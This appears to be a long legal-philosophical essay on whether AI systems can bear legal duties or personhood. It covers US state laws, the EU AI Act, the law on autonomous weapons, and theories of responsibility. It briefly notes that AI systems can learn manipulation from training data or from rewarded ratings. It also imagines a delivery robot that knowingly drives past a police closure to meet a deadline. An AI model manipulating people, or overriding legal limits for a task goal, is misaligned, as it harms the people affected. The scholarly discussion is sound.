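Idaho's law provides that AI, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment "shall not be granted personhood". Liebman recounts that the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, soon had to replace her first draft, apparently because it could have denied personhood to humans, who are animals, and to corporations, which are arguably inanimate objects. The final version, in force since July 2022, specifies "nonhuman" animals and protects the status of existing kinds of business.

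The Idaho law does not define personhood, so it is unclear whether it bars rights, duties or both. It appears in the part of the state code on parties to civil lawsuits, which suggests that an AI system can neither sue nor be sued. This would rule out both rights and duties, at least those that civil courts enforce. On a narrower reading, the law denies machines only full personhood, and legislators could still give a machine a particular duty.

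Nichols's main concern was rights. She told a committee that giving personhood to AI, animals and rivers would make their rights equal to those of her listeners and their grandchildren. When asked for examples of harm, she said the owners of a planned brothel in Texas were about to give its robots workers' rights. Another legislator said that he loved his tractor and his car, "but they don't count", a view that doesn't depend on a theory of choice.

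Utah's law is clearer. A chapter of the state's code headed *Legal Personhood* defines the term as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or any other kind of person. It forbids courts, the legislature and other public bodies with power to make rules or judge disputes from granting AI legal personhood or recognising it. The ban therefore covers both rights and duties, though one could argue that imposing a single duty does not amount to granting legal personhood. The law took effect in May 2024. The following January the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights organisation, challenged it in a Utah court, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional. A future legislature could also repeal it, like any ordinary statute.

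Tennessee legislators changed the definition of "person" in the state's code so that it no longer includes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or "any type of machine", according to FastDemocracy, a service that tracks legislation. The law firm Orrick dates the change to April 23, 2026. A machine in Tennessee therefore has none of the rights or duties that the code assigns to a "person". But the definition does not prevent legislators from writing rules specifically for machines, such as Florida's provision that gives delivery robots the rights and duties of pedestrians.

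The sponsors' original bill also dealt with the meaning of "life" and "natural person", but the state senate reduced it to the definition of "person", according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) presents it as a response to, among other things, companies that had appointed robots as chief executives. The worry there is about robots having power over humans, which differs from both Nichols's fear for human rights and the fear that companies will blame their machines.

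A bill in Ohio contains the most explicit ban on duties for AI systems. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, explains that it would declare AI systems "nonsentient", deny them legal personhood, prohibit them from marrying, running a business, owning property or bearing liability, and make their users liable. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to keep humans in control of machines, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. He introduced it in September 2025, and in August 2026 the Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* still listed it as before a House committee. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* describes a similar proposal, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", which would prevent the law from regarding any AI system as conscious or self-aware.

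Liebman considers the Idaho and Utah laws a conservative reaction to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. That explanation does not fit the proposal that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative in Kentucky, announced in September 2026. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that the proposal would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes the aim as stopping people from avoiding responsibility for a crime just because they used AI to commit it. Denying that AI is a person would normally mean that it has neither rights nor duties, but Camuel's stated purpose concerns only the duties of humans.

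### Manipulation that nobody intended

The European Union regulates some behaviour that looks intentional without attributing the intention to anyone. Its AI Act bans certain AI systems that use manipulative techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices explain that a system can fall under the ban even if no human intended it to manipulate anyone. It might have learned to manipulate from examples in its training data, or because people who rated its answers during training unwittingly rewarded manipulation.

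The Commission thus describes manipulation as something a machine can do by itself. But the machine breaks no rule, because the prohibition applies to the companies and other organisations that sell or use AI systems. The Act does not create a legal status for advanced robots, which the European Parliament had suggested in 2017. The Commission's approach is almost the reverse of the majority's in *Quoine*. The Singapore judges had to find a human whose knowledge counted before they could apply their rule, whereas a European regulator can start from what the system did to people. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so judges may take a narrower view.

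### A false claim or an unwanted defence?

Few of these decisions and laws rest on a finding that machines cannot choose. The Singapore trial judge made such a finding about programs that followed their programmer's instructions exactly, and the judges in *Thaler* made one only in passing. The Ohio and Missouri bills are more sweeping, but they concern sentience, the capacity to feel or have experiences, which is different from the capacity to choose. A machine might follow a rule without feeling anything, just as a newborn child can feel without being able to follow a rule. A legislature can also tell courts to treat machines as nonsentient without evidence that they are.

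Concern that people will use machines to avoid responsibility explains more of the pattern. It is the declared purpose of the Kentucky proposal and probably accounts for the tribunal's impatience with Air Canada. Liebman notes that AI personhood could protect people from liability for what they create, much as corporate personhood does now. But this concern does not explain every case, since Thaler wanted a copyright, not an escape from blame, and the Idaho legislators were mostly defending the special standing of human beings.

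Denying machines personhood is a roundabout way to stop humans from blaming their machines. A legislature could instead provide that the use of AI is no defence, and that rule would apply whether or not machines can choose.

A ban on personhood also does not guarantee that a human will be responsible. If nobody at the delivery company knew that the police had closed the road, a prosecutor in Tennessee still could not convict anyone of knowingly disobeying the order. A rule like Camuel's would not help, because people who never knew about the order do not need AI as a defence.

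## Rules on targeting in war, a field where the law insists on human addressees

The law of armed conflict requires humans to make certain judgements before they use force, which is meant to prevent responsibility gaps like the one on the closed road. Governments have argued for more than a decade about what this requirement means for weapons that select their own targets. The claim that rules presupposing choice cannot apply to objects has received more work here than in any other field.

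Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts particular weapons. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces one settled principle to the treaty's expert group. In 2019 the group stated that the law of armed conflict imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines".

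### Three rules and the judgements they demand

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank nearly always qualifies. A civilian truck qualifies only while an army is using it, for example to carry soldiers to the front.

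People are harder to classify. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is helping the enemy, but not if he is stealing for personal gain. Attacking soldiers who surrender is also forbidden, but governments disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France regard it as a surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. Distinction therefore requires judging what other people intend, sometimes within seconds.

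Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a radar next to a block of flats. She has to estimate how many residents the strike would hurt, including through foreseeable later effects such as those of a power cut. She also has to judge how much military advantage destroying the radar would bring that day, since the same radar may matter much less a week later. Then she has to compare the two, although they have no common unit. Some of the experts Bruun and colleagues consulted pointed out that programming this comparison would require someone to put numbers on the values involved.

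Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. They include verifying the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The attacker must take all feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible given military and humanitarian considerations. This duty is the clearest case of a rule that presupposes choice, because it governs how people choose among their options. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, places these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

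### Reviewing weapons and instructing people

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a human has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Even a device as simple as a landmine qualifies, because the victim sets it off and no person chooses the victim. States were regulating such devices by 1907, when they agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them.

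Weapons law treats all of these devices as legal objects. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Among other things, the reviewers ask whether a user can direct the weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects. If not, the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and nobody may use it. Like a check of a delivery robot's brakes, the review tests how the device performs, not whether it obeyed a rule.

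In a weapons review, features that might make a machine seem able to choose count against it. The ICRC argues that if machine learning lets a weapon change how it functions after activation, the user may be unable to foresee what it will strike, so the weapon is probably indiscriminate by nature. Human soldiers also learn and change their minds during battle, but no state reviews them as weapons. Their commanders train and instruct them, and a soldier who shoots a prisoner has himself broken the law.

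On the ICRC's account, an autonomous weapon can't have duties under these rules, so its user has to carry all of them. Before activating it, she must make sure that every strike it might carry out will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. She must also allow for any change in circumstances that she could reasonably foresee. Her duty is heavier than that of an infantry officer, who doesn't have to vouch in advance for every shot the company might fire, because each soldier is bound by the same rules.

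### What a commander may leave to a machine

Bruun and colleagues drew on government submissions and a workshop with 27 legal experts in Stockholm in November 2022. They found wide agreement that the law does not prevent people from using autonomous functions to inform, support and carry out parts of their targeting decisions. On this view, a machine may search for targets and compare what it detects with a stored profile. Some states and experts would also let it calculate elements of the expected civilian harm or flag gaps in the available information. But the experts also agreed, for four reasons, that the law limits how much people can leave to machines.

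One reason was that some rules explicitly address humans. The experts' favourite example was Article 57, which Bruun and colleagues describe as one of only a few such rules. The customary version of the rule, which also binds states that never joined the treaty, does not specify who must take the precautions. Even Article 57 does not use the word "human" for those who must take them, though its drafters in 1977 almost certainly had only humans in mind. The treaty text is therefore weaker evidence than the experts' near-unanimity suggests.

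They also argued that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. As one participant put it, "the law does not bite on machines". That is probably true of current law, but lawmakers could change it.

The most substantial reason was that rules such as proportionality require judgements about a particular situation that nobody can reduce to technical indicators. Another rule requires an attacker to presume that someone is a civilian in case of doubt. Most or all of the experts thought that engineers might be able to program a weapon to register doubt, but that this should only be an extra safeguard on top of a human's evaluation. Bruun and colleagues noticed that governments and experts disagree about whether the limits are legal or merely technical. A machine that was good enough at assessing situations would remove the limits only if they were technical.

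The remaining reason is ethical and does not depend on what machines can do. Several governments and the ICRC appeal to the Martens Clause, which protects people in war under "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". Governments disagree, however, about what the clause implies for autonomous weapons.

The United States and the United Kingdom read the three rules more permissively. In their view, commanders may rely heavily on autonomous functions as long as the decisions reflect human agency and humans remain accountable. They think a human can exercise the necessary judgement well before the weapon strikes. Germany has argued that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself, so a human does not always have to switch it off.

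Article 36, a campaign group named after the provision on weapons reviews, had taken a stricter position in April 2015. It told a meeting of government experts that the law is "a human framework, addressed to humans", and that machines do not make legal judgements or apply legal rules. Its reason was that computation is not equivalent to human deliberation "within a social framework". This argument was easier to accept in 2015, when no machine could discuss whether an attack was proportionate. A language model can now produce such a discussion, so the argument has to rest on the social framework. Soldiers justify their actions to one another and answer to courts, and a machine could produce a flawless legal analysis without doing either.

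### Compliance without disobedience

In 2014 the international lawyer Marco Sassòli argued that autonomous weapons might comply with the law better than soldiers do, because only human beings can deliberately choose to disobey rules. Many of the worst crimes in war are deliberate, and machines do not take revenge. Some governments make a similar case. At a United Nations meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that autonomous weapons have big advantages for compliance with the law of armed conflict.

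Sassòli's argument leaves out the ways a machine can fail without disobeying. The ICRC mentions hacking, deception by the enemy and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, and it doubts that a weapon could reliably distinguish a soldier laying down his rifle from one about to raise it. It is also no longer obvious that a machine will do what its instructions require, since engineers do not write the behaviour of a trained system line by line.

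Whatever its merits as a prediction, the argument separates executing a rule from being its addressee. A machine executes a rule if it does what the rule requires, for instance by holding fire whenever its sensors detect a hospital. It is the addressee if the duty is its own, so that a failure to comply would be its breach. A weapon that could not disobey might execute a rule better than any soldier, but that would not make the duty its own. If it fired at a hospital, lawyers would ask whether the commander had taken enough care, just as they would if a missile's guidance system had failed.

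This conclusion is narrower than the one defenders of the argument from choice want. It explains how the law can benefit from machine compliance without making machines its subjects, but it does not show that machines could never be subjects.

### A weapon or a combatant?

Thompson Chengeta, another international lawyer, is among those who have asked whether a fully autonomous system is still a weapon. A weapon is ordinarily something a fighter uses. A system that decides for itself whom to attack seems to be doing the fighter's job, so "robot combatant" might be a better description.

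A landmine "selects" its victims, but no one regards it as a combatant, so selecting targets is clearly not enough to make a machine one. A mine, however, goes off whenever something triggers it. The question is more serious for a system that could identify several people, compare the reasons for attacking each of them and then attack none.

Reclassifying the system as a combatant rather than a weapon would create practical problems. Combatants have duties, but they also have rights to take part in hostilities and to be treated as prisoners of war if captured, and a robot would have little use for these rights. States would also have no clear duty to review the system before sending it into battle if it were not a weapon. These are good practical reasons to keep calling it a weapon, but they are not evidence that it cannot choose. A state could accept that a system chooses and still insist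 on reviewing it.

### The talks in 2026

In March 2026 the treaty's expert group was working on a draft that stated that humans cannot transfer responsibility and accountability to machines. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, welcomed this in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) and added that chains of command must always be human. According to ThePrint, the draft also called for "context appropriate human judgment and control".

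The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, the report affirms that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance, and includes measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

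The word order mattered to the delegates because "control and human judgment", unlike "human judgment and control", leaves open whether the control must be human. According to United Nations records, Greece preferred the old wording and accepted the new one only because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye's delegate said, in another United Nations transcript, that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control.

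In November the member states met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty. They act by consensus, and the United States and Russia blocked negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia. The expert group will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

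The governments, including those that blocked a treaty, agree that the rules address humans rather than machines. They disagree about how closely a human has to be involved in each attack. Russia told the September meeting that human control is an important part of complying with the law, and that each state should decide what form the control takes.

### When no human judges the particular target

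Suppose a commander sends out an armed drone to attack enemy soldiers in a valley. Hours later, a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, and the drone shoots him. Neither the commander nor anyone else judged whether he was surrendering.

The ICRC holds that an attack by an autonomous drone begins when a commander activates the drone. It argues that humans must make the legal assessments, and that they can do so only before activation because the weapon then operates without them. This position ensures that every attack has a human author, but partly by assuming that it must have one. The United States has taken the view that activating a weapon might not be an attack, and that a single firing might be only part of one. Some of the experts in Stockholm thought that every shot is an attack. If they are right, and each attack needs its own legal assessment, only the drone is in a position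 to make that assessment.

Judging in advance can work when the circumstances are unlikely to change. A commander who activates a weapon that responds only to the signature of a particular type of enemy submarine, in a small area and for a short time, can be fairly sure that whatever it strikes will be a lawful target. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as submarines and radars, and to places without civilians. It wants states to prohibit their use against people, because it finds realistic combat in which such use would not create a significant risk of violations difficult to imagine.

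So the ICRC keeps the human addressee partly by proposing to ban the cases in which no human could make the judgement. Until states agree on such a ban, an army may use the drone anyway, and its commander then has a different duty. She can be at fault for launching a weapon that she should have known might shoot people who surrender. That is a failure of care, whereas a soldier who saw the raised hands and fired would have killed deliberately. But the commander may not be at fault at all. Bruun and colleagues report that states and experts seem to agree that an unintended strike does not violate the law if the attacker took due care and nobody foresaw the malfunction or mistake that caused it.

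A machine can therefore carry out a rule without being its addressee, but the human addressee can fully meet the duty only if she has made the judgement the rule requires. When only the machine is in a position to make that judgement, the law can regulate the launch, but no human can judge whether someone is surrendering when the weapon reaches them. Landmines created the same difficulty, and in 1997 most states responded by banning anti-personnel mines, which the victim sets off. They had little reason to consider alternatives, since a mine cannot recognise a surrender. If a weapon could reliably recognise one, the case for a ban would depend more heavily on the ethical objection.

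## The view that responsibility is attributed to humans and machines alike

The rules on targeting assume that some difference between a commander and a drone makes only the commander answerable. In *Should Autonomous Agents Be Liable for What They Do?*, the legal theorist Jaap Hage (2016) argued that no difference between humans and machines justifies holding only humans responsible, though he did not claim that machines have free will. He thinks people are more like machines than they usually suppose, and since the law holds people responsible anyway, it could hold machines responsible too.

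Hage needs only two of Hart's four senses of "responsible". He calls an agent "responsible" for the acts it causes and "liable" if it has to bear the consequences. He argues first that people can attribute acts to machines, then that nobody deserves to be liable for anything, and finally that only the effects of liability can justify it.

### Acts, intentions and causes

Suppose a woman raises her arm and a robot raises its gripper. Both movements belong to chains of physical causes. Hage accepts that the woman's intention probably corresponds to a brain state that moves her arm, but he denies that the intention as she experiences it adds anything to the process. If it adds nothing, he argues, it is a dubious reason for holding her but not the robot responsible.

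People nevertheless experience themselves as deciding things and making them happen. On what Hage calls the realist view, intentions and free will exist whether or not anybody experiences them, just as a house exists whether or not anybody sees it. Hage defends the attributivist view, on which people ascribe intentions and free will to themselves because of how acting feels, and to others by analogy. If a neighbour does something understandable and nothing seems to be forcing him, they assume he meant to do it.

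According to Hage, people attribute acts and causes in the same way. Legally, a father who deliberately leaves his baby unfed has acted, even if he did not move. When a court finds that an accident caused a loss, it gives the accident a status under legal rules. Responsibility depends on acts and causes, so Hage concludes that people attribute it as well. They can discover facts that are grounds for holding someone responsible, but they cannot discover responsibility itself as they might discover "a pond in the forest".

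If responsibility is something people attribute, they can in theory attribute it to anything. A tribe may blame a drought on angry gods, and courts hold companies liable. Hage concludes that people could also treat a robot's movements as acts, and that the question is whether they should. Brożek and Jakubiec would object that the public must also be able to make sense of the attribution.

Hage's two views leave out a plausible third. Intentions may be like illnesses, which a doctor attributes on the basis of symptoms and can be wrong about. Hage admits that it is unclear whether anyone explicitly holds the realist view, and he makes it easy to reject by treating intentions as felt experiences. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. Without the intention to vote, he would not have raised his arm, and with that intention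 he would have raised it in similar circumstances too. An exact description of his neurons would be too specific to explain this. If List is right, intentions make a difference to what happens, and people who attribute one to a machine can be mistaken.

### The intentional stance

Hage uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance to decide when it makes sense to treat something as an agent. Taking this stance towards a system means predicting its behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A chess player can predict a program's next move by assuming it wants checkmate and believes a certain move will bring checkmate closer. Hage thinks the same approach is the best way to explain why a self-driving car takes a detour when it has received information that a road is blocked. To that extent, he considers it desirable to attribute agency to some machines.

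For Dennett, anything whose behaviour people can predict usefully and in great detail by attributing beliefs and desires to it is thereby an intentional system. List prefers to treat successful prediction as evidence, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability. He also excludes cases where the intentional stance is unnecessary. We could say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is colder, but a mechanical explanation is simpler and at least as good.

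Even when the intentional stance is the best way to predict a machine, that isn't enough reason to hold the machine liable. Chess players say their programs want to win, but nobody holds the programs liable. Hage therefore needs a separate argument about liability, and most of his paper is about whether anyone deserves to be held liable.

### What an agent can do

Many people think that a careless driver deserves to pay for the damage because he could have recognised that he was driving badly and stopped. Philosophers call this ability reasons-responsiveness. Hage objects that one part of a social practice cannot justify the whole practice. Accident law makes people pay when they could have avoided the harm, but describing how that law works is not a reason for having it. So Hage looks for a meaning of "could" that does not depend on the law.

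He finds one in the philosophers' idea of a possible world, a complete way that things might have been. His analysis amounts to a formula. An agent *a* can do an act *x*, relative to a set of constraints *C*, if and only if *a* does *x* in at least one possible world that satisfies every constraint in *C*:

$$\mathrm{Can}_C(a,x) \iff \exists w\,(w \text{ satisfies } C \text{ and } a \text{ does } x \text{ in } w)$$

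A constraint may be a law, such as the physical law that metal expands when heated, or a particular fact. If John has just dyed his hair brown, his hair is not red now in any world that includes this fact. Adding a constraint can rule out worlds but never add any, so an agent can do less as more facts are counted.

Hage applies this to a driver who has an accident because his children are quarrelling in the back seat. Whether he could have avoided it depends on what one counts:

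| Constraints | Could he have avoided the accident? |
|---|---|
| The laws of logic and physics | Yes, but so could someone who has never learned to drive |
| Those laws, his driving skills and the state of the car | Yes |
| All of these, the quarrel and every other fact up to that moment | No if determinism is true; otherwise perhaps, but only by chance |

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. If it is true and every fact counts as a constraint, the accident was the only possible outcome. If it is false, two outcomes may have been possible, but nothing about the driver settled which one occurred, because the constraints already include everything about him. Hage thinks the driver does not deserve to be liable in either case.

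Courts avoid this problem by ignoring some facts. They consider the driver's skills but not the quarrel, and conclude that he could have avoided the accident. Hage asks why they ignore the quarrel but would not ignore, say, the fact that someone had never learned to drive. He answers that courts have already decided what to expect of drivers. The finding that the driver could have done otherwise is therefore part of the judgement against him and cannot be the reason for it.

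If this is right, free will is no reason to treat humans and machines differently. A machine's behaviour also follows from its earlier states or involves chance, so the machine deserves liability no more than the driver does.

### Liability for a purpose

Hage still sees a role for holding people liable, but he thinks that liability has to be forward-looking. He suggests three purposes for it: influencing the liable agent's future conduct, influencing other agents' conduct, and satisfying people who believe that agents should bear the consequences of their acts. He considers that belief false if it means that agents deserve the consequences, but he counts the satisfaction as a benefit as long as people hold the belief.

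Machines serve these purposes less well than humans. Few people believe that machines deserve liability, so few would be satisfied by holding them liable. (Some people do think that programs that earn money by trading shares deserve to pay tax, an exception Hage credits to the computer scientist Joanna Bryson.) Humans are also unlikely to learn much from a machine's punishment, because they do not identify with machines.

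Whether liability serves the first purpose depends on the machine. Liability would not change how a simple trading program behaves, though a programmer who expected his program to be held liable might make it more careful. A more sophisticated machine could consider its own liability when deciding what to do. Hage wrote in 2017 that he knew of no working system that did this, though he thought engineers could probably already build one. A language model can now read a notice about its liability and refer to it in a plan. It would take experiments to find out whether real sanctions would change what such a system does.

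Hage concludes that there is no fundamental reason not to hold machines liable. But he accepts that holding programmers or users liable might work better, and that who should be liable may vary between machines and change over time.

### What determinism leaves in place

Compatibilists think that free will or responsibility can exist even if determinism is true. List cites a recent survey in which almost 60 percent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. If they are right, Hage is wrong to infer that the driver deserves nothing merely because he could not have avoided the accident given all the circumstances.

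Morse (2008), in *Determinism and the Death of Folk Psychology*, gives a lawyer's version of the reply, arguing that free will, in the sense of acting without prior causes, is not a criterion in any legal doctrine. In *Clark v. Arizona* (2006), the US Supreme Court discussed the history of insanity and the mental element of murder at length but mentioned free will only once, in a quotation from a group of psychiatrists.

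According to Morse, the law requires a general capacity to grasp good reasons and be guided by them. People can have this capacity without using it, just as someone who speaks English keeps that ability while silent. Small children have less of it than adults, and some people with severe mental disorders lack it. These differences would be real even in a deterministic world, and so would the difference between a man who hits someone and a man whose arm a stronger person forces against someone's head.

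On this view, the distracted driver had the capacity to attend to the road but failed to use it. Courts can leave out the quarrel without deciding against him in advance, because they are asking whether he would usually notice a hazard and brake, including on days when his children were noisy. The answer does not depend on whether anybody wants to blame him.

Morse concedes that no scientific finding can settle how much of this capacity the law should require. Hage might say that this makes the capacity itself a matter of attribution, but Hage does not distinguish clearly enough between measuring a capacity and deciding how much of it is enough. For example, children's heights are facts even though a fairground makes a choice about safety when it sets a minimum height for a ride.

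Hage could better reply that even if people can respond to reasons, someone still has to explain why failing to do so makes a person deserve to suffer. Morse shows that the law has a consistent way to tell responsible people from others, but this doesn't establish that anyone deserves punishment. He also reports that compatibilists regard responsibility as a morally desirable practice that people have constructed for good reasons. So Morse and Hage agree that people made the practice, and they disagree mostly about whether desert can be one of the reasons for it.

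### Possible for the agent

Morse's reply does not show that the driver could have done otherwise at that moment. In *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered* (Morse 2023), he calls it "too facile" to explain responsibility without alternative possibilities, and he points to List's argument that people have such possibilities even if something like determinism is true.

*Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List 2011) distinguishes what is physically possible from what is possible for an agent. It defines determinism in terms of histories, the paths a system can take through its possible states. A system is deterministic if any two possible histories that are the same up to some time stay the same forever after. Whether a system is deterministic can depend on how finely one describes its states.

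A driver approaching a junction wants to get home and sees a red light. Millions of slightly different arrangements of particles would fit that description. Suppose that, at the physical level, each arrangement has only one possible future, but that some lead to braking and others to driving on. At the psychological level, the same state can then be followed by either action, so both are possible for the driver.

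List's account of what people mean by "can" is almost the same as Hage's formula. List takes it from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who proposed in 1977 that someone can do something "in view of" certain constraints if doing it is logically consistent with them. Kratzer imagined a judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, and a professor who replies that, given the whole situation, he could not. The judge was asking in view of only some aspects of the situation, so the professor has answered a different question.

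Hage and List therefore agree that the answer depends on which facts count. Hage thinks a social practice selects them. List thinks the best scientific theory of human behaviour selects them, and that this is a theory of beliefs, desires and options, such as economists' decision theory. Physicists cannot explain why people vote or keep promises by tracking particles, even if fundamental physics fixes every movement. If List is right, courts have a reason to leave out the driver's exact brain state, and that reason is independent of any wish to blame him. But it does not obviously extend to the quarrel, because a psychologist explaining the accident would certainly mention the quarrel.

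List also responds to the worry that an undetermined action is merely a matter of luck. Martin Luther reportedly said that he could do no other than stand by his criticism of the Church. List thinks that Luther could have recanted, but that only standing firm fitted his convictions. An action can have real alternatives and still be the only one the agent had good reason to choose, which weakens the second half of Hage's dilemma.

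One weak point of the account is that an outcome can be consistent with an agent's state without being under the agent's control, as when someone who does not know the combination of a safe opens it by luck. List mentions that one could also require that the agent would succeed if they tried, but he sets this complication aside. He also accepts that a deterministic psychology would undermine free will in his sense, though he thinks one unlikely. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) uses a probabilistic model to argue that, on List's own assumptions, physical determinism does rule out alternatives for the agent.

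### Resentment

*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) raises a different problem for Hage. Strawson described an "optimist" who is untroubled by determinism because blame and punishment still regulate behaviour. He thought the optimist had left something out, and that good effects are not "even the right sort" of basis for these practices as people understand them. He also described a sceptic who believes that guilt and blame make no sense whether or not determinism is true. Hage rejects desert as the sceptic does, then justifies liability as the optimist does.

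Strawson starts from ordinary relationships. If someone steps on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I will resent him only in the second case. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are responses to the goodwill or ill will people show one another. Some excuses, such as "He didn't know", remove the resentment without changing how people see the person. Others, such as "He's only a child", suggest that he is not someone to resent in the ordinary way, at least for now.

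Determinism supports neither kind of excuse, because it does not imply that everyone acts in ignorance or that every adult is a child. As The Open University's *New light on compatibilist versus incompatibilist debate* explains, Strawson thought it "useless" to question resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes as a whole, because they are part of the framework of human life. People who came to believe in determinism and therefore took an "objective attitude" to one another, without such feelings, would live in a very different world.

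This is a serious objection to Hage's account of human responsibility. People resent an insult without first asking whether resentment is useful, and a victim who heard that the court had convicted her attacker only to influence other people might feel that it had ignored what he did to her. The objection is weaker if McGeer (2014) is right that Strawson's own defence of responsibility is partly consequentialist, or based on the good effects of holding people responsible. Strawson and Hage would then disagree mainly about whether effects are all that matters.

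On another reading of Strawson, nobody can defend or attack a whole practice with ideas that the practice itself creates. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* describes this reading as hard to reconcile with Strawson's text, but the principle is interesting in its own right. Hage relies on the part about defending a practice when he refuses to let capacity justify the law of accidents. The part about attacking one would count against him, because he uses the idea of desert to argue that nobody deserves to be liable.

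Strawson's approach also gives a reason, unrelated to free will, to treat robots differently. People do not generally expect goodwill from a delivery robot, so they have little to resent when it blocks the pavement. This could change if robots became colleagues or companions. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2015 study by Shepherd that found people ascribe free will to robots only if they presume the robots are conscious.

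### Raising machines or lowering humans

Hage allows that machines can be held liable, but gives up the claim that humans deserve what the law does to them. He acknowledges that the likeness between humans and machines supports machine responsibility only if we assume that humans are responsible despite it. Someone who rejected that assumption could accept everything else he writes and conclude that neither humans nor machines are responsible. *The Objective Attitude* tries to make that conclusion easier to live with by arguing that people can view one another objectively and still keep parts of the attitudes they fear losing.

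Lowering humans to the level of machines weakens the protection that legal excuses give people. If only effects justify liability, the reason to excuse a driver who has a seizure is that excusing such people does more good than punishing them. Hage, a utilitarian, could argue that it nearly always does. But Hart wanted excuses to protect people even when punishing them would make the law more effective, and Hage's theory doesn't guarantee that protection.

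The compatibilist reply avoids this problem and lets a competent adult deserve blame. But it doesn't guarantee that machines will remain excluded, because neither Morse's nor List's reasoning requires an agent to be biological. List argues that an AI system can have free will if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does. He adds that moral responsibility requires more, including a capacity for moral thought. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that the philosopher Frank Martela found that two agents powered by language models met the conditions for free will.

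Excluding machines from responsibility altogether requires a difference between them and humans other than determinism. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* locates this difference in robots' history, which would deprive them of autonomy in a way that undermines responsibility. This is more promising than an appeal to free will, because engineers can give a robot its goals deliberately and in detail, whereas parents who try to do this to a child rarely succeed. But the difference is one of degree, and it shrinks as training produces behaviour that the engineers did not specify.

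### The closed road again

Suppose that the delivery robot detected the police barrier and drove on because lunch was due at noon. The intentional stance works well here. We can explain the robot's behaviour by saying that it knew the road was closed and was trying to meet the deadline, and from this we can predict that it would have stopped if the customer had wanted dinner instead.

Hage's formula gives the same range of answers for the robot as for the distracted driver. If one takes into account the software, the camera image, the instructions and every other fact, either the robot could only have driven on or chance decided whether it stopped. Chance is a realistic possibility because operators often let a language model choose its words partly at random. If one takes into account only the robot's general ability to recognise barriers and stop, it could have stopped.

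But engineers can rerun the robot's software on the same image with the deadline removed, and no court can do the same with the driver. If the robot then reliably stops, they have good evidence that it was responding to the deadline. This evidence about the robot doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of its liability, and it makes Hage's claim that people merely attribute capacities less convincing for machines than for humans. People must still choose how reliably a robot has to stop before the law expects it to do so.

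Liability is different, because the robot has no money for a fine, and engineers who want it to stop at barriers can change its instructions or retrain it directly. Making the company liable gives it a reason to make these changes and to set more realistic deadlines. Hage's own test therefore favours holding the company liable at present, as Texas already does by statute. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, supports a similar result by questioning whether such machines act independently. He proposes treating their behaviour as part of a collaboration with humans, who start, supervise and manage it.

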